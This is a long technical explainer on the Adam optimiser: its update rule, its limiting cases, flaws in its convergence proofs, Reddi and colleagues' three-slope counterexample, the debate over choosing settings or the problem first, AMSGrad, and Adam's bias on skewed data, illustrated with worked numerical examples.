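# Why the Adam optimiser fails on some problems, and how far it can be trusted on new ones

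## How Adam works, and three ways an optimiser can fail

Adam (short for adaptive moment estimation) is an algorithm for training neural networks. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) presented it as a method that needs little computation and little tuning, and it has become the usual first choice for training nearly every kind of model, including large language models. Researchers have also found problems on which it does badly, some of them practical, such as image classification, and some small enough to work through by hand. They disagree about why, and most of their explanations start from a particular part of the update rule.

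A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones on the training data. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent (GD) updates each parameter by subtracting its gradient entry times a small number, the learning rate. With a billion training examples, each step would need a pass through all of them, so people estimate the gradient from a random sample, called a batch. This method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD often comes with momentum, which means that each step follows a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one.

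### The update

GD and SGD apply one learning rate to every parameter. Adam is an adaptive method: it gives each parameter its own step size, based on the gradients that parameter has had so far. It stores two numbers per parameter, m and v, which both start at zero. With g for the parameter's latest gradient entry, θ for the parameter itself and t for the number of the step, each step has four parts:

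1. Update the first moment, a running average of gradients: m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g.
2. Update the second moment, a running average of squared gradients: v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g².
3. Correct both for having started at zero: m̂ = m / (1 − β1ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β2ᵗ).
4. Move the parameter: θ ← θ − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here α is the learning rate and ε, the stability constant, is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested α = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Each β sets its average to cover roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, which is about ten for the gradients and a thousand for their squares. The ratio α/√v̂ is the effective step size, the multiplier that Adam applies to a parameter's averaged gradient.

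The third part, bias correction, matters mostly at the start. After one step, m holds only a tenth of the gradient and v only a thousandth of its square, so without the correction the first step would be 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. When Kingma and Ba trained a small generative network without the correction, training became unstable for β2 close to 1, especially in the first few passes through the data. On language models, Orvieto and Gower found in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) that bias correction helped early on but left the final result almost unchanged.

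Take a parameter that starts at 0.5 and has gradients of 2, 1 and −1 in its first three steps, under the default settings. (ε is too small to affect any digit below.)

| Step | g | m | v | m̂ | √v̂ | m̂/√v̂ | Parameter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.004000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.499000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.280 | 0.004996 | 1.474 | 1.581 | 0.932 | 0.498068 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.152 | 0.005991 | 0.561 | 1.414 | 0.397 | 0.497671 |

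Gradient descent with the same learning rate would go from 0.5 to 0.498, then 0.497, and back up to 0.498. Adam's first step is one learning rate long, however large or small the first gradient is, because m̂ and √v̂ are then the same size. At the second step the gradient halves, but the step shrinks by only 7 per cent. At the third the gradient changes sign, but the parameter keeps decreasing because the weighted average of the three gradients is still positive.

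### Two limits

If β1, β2 and ε are all zero, m equals g and v equals g², so the update becomes α·g/√(g²), which is α times the sign of g. This is sign descent, in which every parameter moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only the direction. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) writes out this reduction and notes that Tieleman and Hinton, who devised Adam's predecessor RMSProp, had already described RMSProp as "the mini-batch version of just using the sign of the gradient".

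Real Adam averages over many past gradients, but sign descent approximates it well when a parameter's gradients hold steady, because m̂ and √v̂ are then nearly equal in size. The approximation is poor when gradients are noisy. If a gradient averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, √v̂ is near 1 and Adam's average step is about a tenth of the learning rate. Kingma and Ba consider this an advantage, because m̂/√v̂ typically shrinks near a minimum, which shortens the steps automatically. Sign descent with a fixed learning rate doesn't shorten its steps, so it gets close to the minimum and then jumps back and forth across it. The conference tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (Schmidt, 2026) shows this on simple quadratic losses.

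In the other limit, √v̂ is much smaller than ε, so the denominator is approximately the constant ε and the update becomes (α/ε)·m̂. This is gradient descent with momentum, with a learning rate of 100,000 under the default settings. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi et al., 2019) shows that if α is set to ε times a fixed η, Adam turns into SGD with momentum at learning rate η as ε grows. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that SGD is a special case of Adam. When Adam loses to SGD in an experiment, the reason may therefore be that the experimenters didn't try large values of ε with α raised to match.

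Kingma and Ba ran into this limit in their own paper. When they trained a convolutional network (the standard design for images at the time) on small photographs, v̂ fell towards zero within a few passes through the data, until ε dominated the denominator. Adam was only marginally better than SGD with momentum on that task. By contrast, when Orvieto and Gower trained language models, they got similar results with every ε they tried from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹⁵, and significantly worse results with 10⁻³.

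Because m and v do not contain ε, one can take the gradients from a finished run and work out exactly how far they would have moved a weight under a different ε. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) builds a test on this, though the replay leaves out any change that different steps would have made to later gradients. Some papers, including *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), write the denominator as √(v + ε). An ε of 10⁻⁸ under the root starts to matter for gradients around 10⁻⁴, ten thousand times larger than in Kingma and Ba's version.

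### What the update ignores, and what it depends on

Away from the ε limit, the overall scale of the gradient has no effect on Adam's steps. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 1,000, so their ratio doesn't change. Gradients of 2,000, 1,000 and −1,000 would give the same three steps as in the table, whereas gradient descent would move the parameter from 0.5 to −1.5 in a single step.

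Adam's path depends on the choice of coordinates. Sign descent shows why. Suppose a loss has two parameters and its gradient is (1, 0). Sign descent then moves along the first axis, in line with the gradient. If the axes are turned by 30 degrees, the gradient of the same loss becomes (0.87, 0.5). Sign descent now takes equal steps in both coordinates, so it moves at 45 degrees, 15 degrees away from the gradient. Gradient descent takes the same path in either set of axes, a property called rotation equivariance. Adam lacks this property because, like sign descent, it divides each coordinate separately.

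Adam's step size also depends on how the gradient has recently changed, because m and v respond to changes at different speeds. If a parameter's gradient stays at 1 for a long time and then jumps to 10, m adjusts within a couple of dozen steps at the default settings, but v takes thousands. About 17 steps after the jump, Adam's steps are therefore about 5.2 times the learning rate. If the gradient drops from 1 to 0.1 instead, steps are still only about a sixth of their normal length a thousand steps later. A smaller β2 reduces these effects considerably. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that OpenAI used β2 = 0.95 to train GPT-3, as did Meta for Llama 2 and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3. At that value, the same tenfold jump takes the step only about 11 per cent above the learning rate.

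### Adam's relatives

RMSProp is essentially Adam with β1 = 0. It divides the gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, but does not average the gradients themselves. AdaGrad, which is older, divides by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far, which means its effective step size can only shrink.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) introduced AMSGrad. It uses the largest v seen so far in the denominator, so a run of small gradients cannot shrink the denominator.

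AdamW changes how Adam applies weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step to discourage overfitting. Many programs did this by adding a multiple of the weight to its gradient. In SGD, this is equivalent to shrinking the weight directly. In Adam, the added term is also divided by √v̂, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved the decay outside the division.

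Muon is a newer optimiser that updates a whole weight matrix at once. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions. Muon keeps the directions of the gradient matrix and sets all its factors to one. Schmidt describes Muon without momentum as sign descent applied to those factors.

### Wide use and a faulty proof

Heilman and Mohanty put the 2014 Adam paper at nearly 250,000 citations, making it one of the most cited scientific papers ever. Zhang and colleagues list Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek among the language model families trained with Adam. Adam has proved hard to replace. In the 2024 AlgoPerf competition, which compares training algorithms, only one entry in the self-tuning track beat the AdamW baseline, and Schmidt notes that this entry was AdamW with different step sizes.

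Adam's original convergence proof was wrong, though its popularity never depended on that proof. Kingma and Ba considered a sequence of convex (bowl-shaped) losses and claimed that Adam's regret, its total loss minus that of the best single fixed answer, grows so slowly that the average per step goes to zero. Their proof adds up terms, each the product of the squared distance from the best answer and the change since the last step in √v̂/α, the inverse of the effective step size. They replaced every squared distance with its largest possible value so that neighbouring terms cancel, which is valid only if √v̂/α never falls. It never falls under AdaGrad, but it can under Adam because v decays after a large gradient. Reddi and colleagues identified this mistake, along with problems in two supporting lemmas, and built a simple convex problem on which Adam moves towards the worst available point.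 They proposed AMSGrad as a fix, but its proof also had a flaw, which *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) set out to correct.

### Three kinds of failure

"Adam fails" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is of a different sort.

An optimiser may fail to reach the minimum, so the training loss stays above its lowest possible value. Sometimes this happens only because sign descent keeps hopping around the minimum, which a shrinking learning rate fixes. A steady drift towards the wrong point is worse, because smaller steps only slow it down. Convergence proofs and counterexamples are about this kind of failure.

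An optimiser may also reach a minimum that does badly on new data. Large networks can often fit their training examples in many different ways, and solutions that fit equally well have the same training loss. Which one training reaches depends on the optimiser, and researchers call its tendency towards certain solutions implicit bias. Detecting this failure requires measuring errors on examples the network has not seen. A correct convergence proof would not rule it out, since both the good solution and the bad one are minima. Other parts of the training recipe can also make a network do badly on new data, and Loshchilov and Hutter trace much of Adam's weakness on image classification to weight decay.

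Finally, training may become unstable, so that a falling loss suddenly jumps or the parameters diverge. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2/L, where L measures how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. Above that threshold, each step overshoots by more than the last. Adam's effective step size changes during training and rises as gradients shrink. Under the default settings, a single nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros produces a step of about 3.2 times the learning rate. Kingma and Ba gave this as the upper bound, but an inequality in the appendix of Reddi and colleagues' paper puts the bound at about 7.3 times the learning rate, which gradients growing by 11 per cent a step would approach. Even a step of ordinary length can raise the loss where it curves sharply, and tiny gradients do not guarantee tiny steps because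 Adam discards the scale of the gradient.

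## A three-step convex problem on which Adam moves the wrong way

The counterexample that Reddi and colleagues published in 2018 has a single parameter, x, which can take any value from −1 to 1. If an update would carry x outside this interval, x goes to the nearer end instead. The loss at each step is a straight line through zero, and only its slope varies. In the shortest version, the slopes repeat in the order C, −1, −1, with C a little larger than 2. The three losses add up to (C − 2)·x, so the best fixed value of x is −1.

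With C = 2.2, gradient descent moves x down by 2.2 learning rates and then up by one learning rate twice, a net 0.2 learning rates down per cycle. It therefore drifts to −1 and then stays within two learning rates of it, while Adam can drift to +1, the worst point in the interval.

Adam moves the wrong way because it includes the square of each new gradient in v before dividing that gradient by √v. The slope of 2.2 raises v, so Adam divides it by a larger √v. By the time the slopes of −1 arrive, v has begun to decay, so Adam divides them by less. It therefore shortens the one step in the right direction more than the two steps in the wrong direction.

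### One cycle in numbers

Set β1 = 0, so that m is simply the latest gradient, set β2 = 0.5, and ignore ε. After a few cycles v repeats the same three values, one after each slope. Each value follows from the one before it:

- V₁ = 0.5·V₃ + 0.5·2.2²
- V₂ = 0.5·V₁ + 0.5·1²
- V₃ = 0.5·V₂ + 0.5·1²

Solving these gives the steady second moments and Adam's three moves, here in units of the learning rate.

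| Slope | v | √v | Move of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 3.194 | 1.787 | −1.23 |
| −1 | 2.097 | 1.448 | +0.69 |
| −1 | 1.549 | 1.244 | +0.80 |

The three moves add up to +0.26. In the loss, the large slope outweighs the two small ones by 2.2 to 2, but after the division the small ones outweigh it by 1.49 to 1.23. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam gets from −1 to +1 in about 23,000 steps and stays there. Its loss is then +0.2 per cycle, against −0.2 at the best point, so its regret grows by 0.4 every three steps. A learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t only delays the arrival, because the steps still add up to an unlimited distance.

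Adam's drift depends on β2. At β2 = 0 Adam is sign descent, which takes one step down and two steps up per cycle whatever the size of C. The drift is almost zero at β2 = 0.8, and above that Adam moves the right way, by 0.07 learning rates per cycle at 0.9 and 0.13 at 0.999. When β2 is large, v hardly changes within a cycle, so Adam divides all three gradients by nearly the same number and roughly preserves their relative sizes. Reddi and colleagues took this as a reason for the usual advice to keep β2 large.

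The pattern of slopes is based on failures seen in practice. Adam and its relatives had failed on tasks with large output spaces, where only a few batches give large, informative gradients. In a classifier with thousands of classes, for example, the score of a rare class gets a strong push upwards when that class appears and a weak push downwards on nearly every other example. Adam shortens the strong pushes.

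### A failing problem for every setting

Raising β2 fixes Adam's failure on the slopes 2.2, −1, −1, but Reddi and colleagues proved that no fixed choice works on every problem. For any β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, a condition that the usual settings satisfy, they found a longer cycle of slopes on which Adam ends at +1. The cycle has one slope of C followed by C − 1 slopes of −1, and C has to grow as β2 approaches 1. They proved similar results for slopes in random order and for any fixed ε.

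*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* simulates a repeating cycle of one slope of 1010 followed by a hundred slopes of −10. By the same steady-state arithmetic, now with β1 = 0.9, Adam with β2 = 0.99 drifts towards +1 by about 1.9 learning rates per cycle. At the default β2 of 0.999 it still goes the wrong way, but by only 0.1 learning rates per cycle, so at a learning rate of 0.001 it would need almost two million steps to cross the interval. At 0.9999 it drifts slowly towards −1, as it should.

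Reddi and colleagues' result did not cover the case β1 ≥ √β2, and it needed larger and larger slopes as β2 rose. In July 2026 Heilman and Mohanty removed both limitations using the same three-slope problem. They showed that for every β1 and β2 below 1, and every ε, there is some C slightly above 2 for which Adam converges to +1, with no slope larger than 3.

The proof begins with C = 2, where the slopes cancel and every x is equally good over a full cycle. The steady values of m also sum to zero over the cycle. At β1 = 0.9, for instance, they are 0.107, −0.004 and −0.103. But v is always highest just after the large slope, so Adam divides the positive m by a larger denominator than either of the negative ones. The three moves therefore add up to a drift towards +1, however close β1 and β2 are to 1. Raising C by a tiny amount changes the drift only slightly, so Adam still drifts towards +1,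 although −1 is now the single best answer.

Momentum does not help, for the same reason. A larger β1 spreads the large gradient over several steps, but the positive values of m still occur when v is high. Randomising the order doesn't help either. Heilman and Mohanty drew the slope at random at each step, C with probability one third and −1 otherwise, and proved that Adam still converges to +1. This happens because a recent large slope tends to raise m and v together. The same effect makes Adam settle at the wrong value when it estimates an average from skewed data.

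They extended the fixed-order result to several of Adam's relatives, including AdamW and Muon. For AdamW they moved the interval to [−4, −2], so that weight decay, which pulls x towards zero, also pulls it towards the wrong end. With a single parameter, Muon moves by the sign of m alone. Since m is positive once and negative twice per cycle, Muon takes one step down and two steps up. Muon has no second moment, so tuning β2 cannot fix this.

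At ordinary settings this failure does very little harm on these slopes, though the theorem itself does not measure the harm. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, Adam goes the wrong way only if C lies between 2 and about 2.00005. The average loss is then almost flat, and the regret is less than 0.00004 per step. At a fixed learning rate of 0.001, Adam would need more than 160 million steps to cross the interval. Adam does worse at the same settings on Reddi and colleagues' slopes of 1010 and −10, where the average regret is about 0.2 per step, or 1 per cent of the typical slope. Heilman and Mohanty have therefore settled the theoretical question, but the practical concern still comes from problems with rare, very large gradients.

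### Settings first, or problem first

In 2022 Zhang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that the settings people use all satisfy β1 < √β2, yet train networks well. Examples include the default pair of 0.9 and 0.999, GPT-3's 0.9 and 0.95, and the 0.5 and 0.999 common in image generators. They traced the conflict to the order of the choices. Reddi and colleagues fix β1 and β2 first and then build a problem on which Adam fails with those values, whereas a practitioner starts with a fixed problem and can adjust β1 and β2 to suit it.

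Both claims can hold at once, because every pair of settings fails on some problem, while for each problem in a broad class there are settings with which Adam succeeds. For example, with slopes of 1010 and −10, Adam fails at β2 = 0.999 but not at 0.9999. Heilman and Mohanty also distinguish between choosing the settings first and choosing the problem first, and they do not dispute the positive result.

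To prove that result, Zhang and colleagues split the data into n batches and assume that each batch's gradient changes smoothly as the parameters move, and that batch gradients can exceed a fixed size only where the full gradient is also large. They do not assume an upper limit on the gradients, because such a limit would rule out divergence from the start. Under these conditions Adam converges if β1 < √β2 and β2 is above a threshold that rises with n. The proof uses the effect seen in the three-slope problem. As β2 approaches 1, a single new gradient hardly changes v, so the denominator becomes nearly independent of the gradient in the numerator and the average update lines up with the true gradient.

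The theorem guarantees convergence only in a limited sense. The smallest gradient over T steps of Adam shrinks roughly like log T/√T, down to a floor. The floor is zero if one set of parameters makes the gradient of every batch zero, as can happen when a large network fits all its training examples. Otherwise Adam reaches only a neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient, and the neighbourhood shrinks as β2 approaches 1.

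In the extended version, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the threshold for β2 at 1 − c·(1 − β1ⁿ)/n⁵, where c is a constant no larger than 1. With β1 = 0.9, the default β2 = 0.999 meets it only if the data set makes up three batches or fewer. With a hundred batches, β2 would have to be within about 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. They describe the condition as sufficient and the fifth power as probably not tight, and in 2022 they estimated from training runs that something nearer to n³ applies in practice. Even then, a hundred batches would need a β2 of roughly 0.999999. The theorem therefore shows that each problem has a safe region, but not that the settings people actually use lie inside it.

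Their experiments bear more directly on practice. For each task they tried all 2,500 combinations of 50 values of β1 and 50 of β2, from 0 to 0.98 in steps of 0.02. Two of the tasks used standard image sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On these, the training loss was low for almost every β1 when β2 was large, and about 1.4 times as high when both were small. Bad settings did much more harm on a convex function that they built to defeat Adam, where the error in the bad region was 70 times as high. The sweeps show a broad safe area, but they did not test the most common setting, the default β2 of 0.999.

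The dependence on batch size has more support. For a fixed data set, smaller batches mean a larger n and so a higher threshold for β2. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that smaller batches needed a larger β2 to reach a low training loss. They also reprint other researchers' measurements on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the best β2 was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 128, 0.99 for batches of 512 and 1,024, and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more. One rule of thumb from this literature is to raise β2 to the power of the new batch size divided by the old, so cutting the batch to a tenth changes β2 from 0.95 to about 0.995.

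These measurements agree with the theory on the direction of the effect. They are weaker evidence for its details, because the theorem concerns repeated draws from the same n batches, while language models usually see most of their training text about once. The theorem also does not justify setting β2 as high as possible, because its error bound contains a factor 1/(1 − β2) that grows as β2 approaches 1. Some teams have found 0.999 worse than 0.95 on language models for which 0.95 already worked.

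### The disputed divergence proof

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to show that a large β2 is necessary, with the problem fixed in advance. Their function in the December 2026 version is the average of n parabolas. One is n·x²/2, which curves upwards, and the other n − 1 are each −x²/2, which curves downwards. The average is x²/(2n), with its minimum at zero. At any positive x the batch gradients are n·x once and −x for the rest of the cycle, which is Reddi and colleagues' pattern multiplied by x. Adam discards the multiplier, so if β1 and β2 are small enough, x moves away from zero in every cycle and eventually grows without limit.

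Heilman and Mohanty found several faults in the first 2026 version of this argument. Its functions joined straight lines to parabolas and had jumps except in one special case. The proof covered only that case, and only learning rates that stay constant within each pass through the data. Heilman and Mohanty called these faults fixable. A more serious objection was that one condition in the proof seemed to force β1 below √(1 − β2), so the proof did not cover all settings.

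The December version has no jumps, but it still works out only one case and leaves the others to the reader. It also keeps the restriction on β1. The key inequality requires a quantity smaller than n to be at least n·β1/√(1 − β2), which is impossible unless β1 < √(1 − β2). At β1 = 0.9, β2 must therefore be less than 0.19, far below the values in common use. Zhang and colleagues stated in 2022 that the region of divergence grows to cover all settings as n increases, but the December theorem states only that it expands.

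This does not affect the convergence result, which has a separate proof, but it does weaken the idea of a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous settings. The proven region of divergence needs a small β2, and the proven region of convergence needs a β2 almost equal to 1. Nearly every setting that people use lies between the two, where Adam's behaviour is known mainly from experiments.

The argument about the order of choice assumes that people tune β1 and β2 for the problem at hand, but many use the defaults in standard software, 0.9 and 0.999. Someone who runs the defaults on a new problem has fixed the settings before choosing the problem, as in Reddi and colleagues' theorem. Their 2018 paper had already acknowledged that problem-dependent settings could avoid the failure, but objected that each parameter might then need its own β1, β2 and ε, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive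 method. Zhang and colleagues answer that a single β2, raised as the batches get smaller, is enough. Their theorem supports this, but only with the extreme threshold.

### AMSGrad, and why practice kept Adam

AMSGrad removes the cause of the drift by keeping the largest v so far in its denominator. In the three-slope example with β2 = 0.5, the largest v settles at 3.194, so AMSGrad divides all three gradients by its square root, 1.787. The resulting moves are −1.23, +0.56 and +0.56, a net drift of −0.11 towards the correct end. However, a single early outlier can keep the steps short for the rest of the run, which is most harmful when the objective changes during training.

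Reddi and colleagues proved that AMSGrad's average regret goes to zero on convex problems if x stays within a bounded region, the gradients are bounded and β1 decreases over time. In 2020 Alacaoglu and colleagues proved a similar result for a constant β1 below √β2.

In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran Thi Phuong and Le Trieu Phong described a gap in Reddi and colleagues' original convergence proof for AMSGrad. The proof adds up one term per step, the squared distance to the best point before the step minus the squared distance after it. Each term is multiplied by a factor 1/(1 − β1), which changes over time because β1 does. Reddi and colleagues replaced every factor with the largest one to get an upper bound. That is valid if every term is positive, but a term is negative whenever a step moves x away from the best point. Phuong and Phong showed that this happens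 by running AMSGrad for two steps with slopes of 1010 and −10. The first step moved x from 1 to 0.99684, closer to the best point at −1, and the second moved it away again, to 0.99706. Phuong and Phong found the same gap in Kingma and Ba's proof for Adam and in three later papers.

This flaw was minor, and AMSGrad itself was sound. Phuong and Phong repaired the theorem for two common ways of decreasing β1 and, for the general case, proposed a slightly changed algorithm called AdamX. Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof twelve days after the criticism appeared, with a bound that was worse by a constant factor.

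AMSGrad is guaranteed to work only on convex losses and can fail on others. One example, for a learning rate α, is the wavy loss −(α/2π)·sin(2πx/α), whose slope is −1 at every multiple of α. Suppose x starts at 0 and ε is zero. Every gradient is then −1, so after bias correction m̂ is −1 and √v̂ is 1, and each step moves x by exactly α to the next point with slope −1. Under both Adam and AMSGrad, x grows without limit and the loss never falls, whatever β1 and β2 are. Multiplying the loss by a million doesn't change their path, so the gap to the minimum can be arbitrarily large. In 2023 Philippe Toint published a smooth function of one variable on which, according to Heilman and Mohanty, Adam with a fixed learning rate diverges even without noise, whatever its parameters. The wavy loss is weaker evidence against Adam than the three-slope problem. Gradient descent with learning rate α takes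 the same path on the wavy loss, and a learning rate that shrinks towards zero prevents the divergence there, but it does not stop Adam moving the wrong way on the three-slope problem.

Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam remains more widely used than AMSGrad, although Adam has weaker guarantees. In what Reddi and colleagues called preliminary experiments, AMSGrad performed similarly to Adam or better on common tasks, so users had no reason to expect a dramatic gain from switching. Another reason may be that the wrong drift is slow at β2 = 0.999, even on slopes that Reddi and colleagues designed to produce it, and most training runs would end long before it mattered. The failure is also hard to notice in a large network, because a few parameters drifting the wrong way would raise the loss only slightly.

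The International Conference on Learning Representations gave the counterexample paper a best paper award in 2018 and the Adam paper its Test of Time award in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*). Yushun Zhang, who led the work in Adam's defence, still describes the method's foundation as "surprisingly fragile".

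## Estimating an average from skewed data

In the three-slope problem, Adam's drift stops only because x reaches the end of its interval. Adam makes a related mistake on a simple statistical task with no interval, estimating the mean of random data x. The mean is the single number θ that minimises the average of (θ − x)² over the data.

SGD finds the average. The gradient for one data point x is 2(θ − x), so each step moves θ part of the way towards x. If the learning rate at step n is 1/(2n), then θ after n steps is exactly the average of the first n points.

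Suppose x is 0 nine times in ten and 10 once in ten, so its mean is 1. At θ = 1, the nine zeros give gradients of 2 each and the single 10 gives −18, so the gradients cancel. But sign descent ignores the size of each gradient. When θ is between 0 and 10, it moves down nine times for every move up, so with a shrinking learning rate it settles at 0, the median. The average squared distance there is 10, compared with 9 at the mean.

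The sign of a noisy gradient can be wrong most of the time. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) gives an example in which the true gradient is 4.1, yet nine out of ten noisy gradients are negative. The paper also proves that if the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the sign is wrong at most half the time, however large the noise. According to *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019), such noise acts like a smaller learning rate, so it slows sign descent without sending it to the wrong place.

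### Why the error shrinks with β2 and the batch size

Adam's error has the same cause here as in the three-slope problem: a large gradient enlarges its own denominator.

In the example, the average squared gradient at θ = 1 is 36. Suppose v is also 36, β2 is 0.9 and there is no momentum. When x is 0, v falls to 32.8 and θ moves down by 2/√32.8, or 0.35 learning rates. When x is 10, v rises to 64.8 and θ moves up by 18/√64.8, or 2.24 learning rates. Nine moves down total 3.14 and one move up is 2.24, so θ drifts towards 0 by about 0.9 learning rates every ten examples. If Adam divided every gradient by √36, the moves would cancel, with 3 down and 3 up. With β2 = 0.999 they nearly cancel, with 3.001 down and 2.988 up, because one gradient hardly changes v.

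As θ falls below 1, the average gradient turns negative and pushes θ back up, so Adam settles where the two effects balance. Without momentum, that point is, to a first approximation, (1 − β2)·S/(2σ²M) from the mean, where σ² is the variance of the data, M is the batch size, and S is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures skew. For these data S is 72 and σ² is 9, so the error is about 4(1 − β2)/M.

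| β2, with batches of one example and β1 = 0 | Where θ settles |
|---|---|
| 0 (sign descent) | 0 |
| 0.9 | about 0.6 |
| 0.99 | about 0.96 |
| 0.999 | about 0.996 |

Setting the momentum parameter β1 to 0.9 reduces the error by about a third at β2 = 0.95, but by only 1 per cent at β2 = 0.999.

Larger batches help because averages of many points are less skewed than the points themselves. Even sign descent benefits, since it settles at the median of the batch averages, which is 0.94 for batches of 32. The improvement is uneven when the data have only two values. Batches of 7 give 1.43, while batches of 10 happen to give exactly 1.

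If the denominator used only gradients from before those in the numerator, the two would be independent and the pulls would cancel exactly at the mean. Wang and Klabjan (2022), in *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of Adam*, credit this diagnosis to Zhou and colleagues. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues attributed Adam's failure on Reddi and colleagues' counterexample to the correlation between gradient and denominator, and proposed a version of Adam without that correlation. Wang and Klabjan note that Zhou and colleagues did not prove that their version converges.

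### The Adam symmetry theorem

Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, worked out exactly when Adam finds the right answer on this kind of problem. Their assumptions are:

- The loss is the squared distance between the parameters and a random data point, which may have any number of coordinates.
- The data points are independent draws from a distribution with at most two possible values.
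- β1² is less than β2, which holds at all common settings, and ε is any positive number.
- The learning rate never rises, and it shrinks to zero, but not too fast. For example, it may fall like 1/nʳ for any r between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, Adam converges to the minimum at every batch size if and only if the data distribution is symmetric, meaning that reflecting it through some central point leaves it unchanged. If the data take only two values, each must appear half the time. For symmetric data, Adam's typical distance from the minimum is at most a constant times the square root of the learning rate, as it is for SGD.

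For skewed data, the theorem guarantees only that Adam fails at some batch size, so Adam can still succeed by luck at others, as with the batches of 10 above. The convergence result is broader than the failure result because it covers any bounded symmetric data, not just data with two values.

The proof relies on the Adam vector field, the average direction in which Adam would move if θ stayed fixed while m and v settled into their long-run behaviour. Adam can converge only to a point where this average is zero. The terms that link each gradient to its own denominator cancel at the mean when the data are symmetric, but not when they are skewed.

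Shrinking the learning rate does not remove the error, because it shortens the steps in both directions equally. Moving β2 closer to 1 during training would remove it, but practitioners usually keep β2 fixed.

### Divergence from every starting point

Wang and Klabjan give a counterexample that doesn't need the interval Reddi and colleagues used. It has one parameter w, a constant δ greater than 1, and two possible losses, w²/(2δ) + δ⁴w and w²/(2δ) − w. The first appears with probability (1 + δ)/(1 + δ⁴). Both losses curve upwards everywhere, and their average is lowest at w = −δ².

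After completing the square, the two losses are, up to constants, squared distances from −δ⁵ and δ, so this is the averaging task again. With δ = 10, the data are −100,000 about once in 900 draws and 10 otherwise, and their mean is −100.

Wang and Klabjan proved that for large enough δ, Adam does not converge to the minimum from any starting point, including the minimum itself. This holds even if the learning rate shrinks, as long as the sum of the learning rates is infinite. They argue by contradiction. If w settled near the minimum, Adam's average step there would be positive, so w would drift away.

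They also showed that Adam can fail even with batches of N − 1 examples from a data set of N, provided N is large enough. At the minimum, the gradients of all N examples add up to zero, so a batch that omits one example has a gradient equal to minus the omitted gradient, divided by N − 1. Dividing every gradient by the same number doesn't make Adam's steps smaller, and the batch gradients are as skewed as the single-example gradients, but in the opposite direction.

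On an averaging problem, Adam settles at a distance from the minimum that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(N − 1). It does not strictly converge to the minimum, but the error can be tiny. Full-batch Adam has no such error, and earlier researchers have proved that it converges under suitable learning rates.

Wang and Klabjan conclude that the variance of the gradients causes Adam to diverge. The symmetry theorem suggests that the cause is skew, at least on quadratic losses, since symmetric noise does no lasting harm there however large its variance. Their remedy, VRAdam, occasionally computes the full gradient and uses it to correct the batch gradients, which removes both variance and skew. They report that it beat Adam in training and validation. But less noise can help any optimiser, so the experiments do not show that skew was limiting Adam's performance.

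### Failures that SGD shares

If the learning rate never shrinks, SGD does not converge on the averaging task either. At a fixed rate of 0.05, each step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the latest data point. On the example data, θ keeps fluctuating around the correct average of 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen (2026) proved in *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* that Adam's parameters do not converge to any point if batch sizes stay bounded and the learning rate does not go to zero. They extended this to smooth neural networks whose best possible loss is above zero, and to RMSProp and AMSGrad under further assumptions. AMSGrad's longer memory does not prevent this, because ordinary noise in each new batch still moves the parameters by a noticeable amount. Smaller steps fix this failure but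 do not reduce Adam's error on skewed data.

Networks can also miss the best solution for reasons that have little to do with the optimiser. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. In a randomly initialised network, some of these units output zero on every training example, so they get no gradient and stay inactive, even though using them could have lowered the loss. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, proved that the chance of missing the lowest possible training loss approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper. The result covers SGD, Adam, AMSGrad and several other optimisers.

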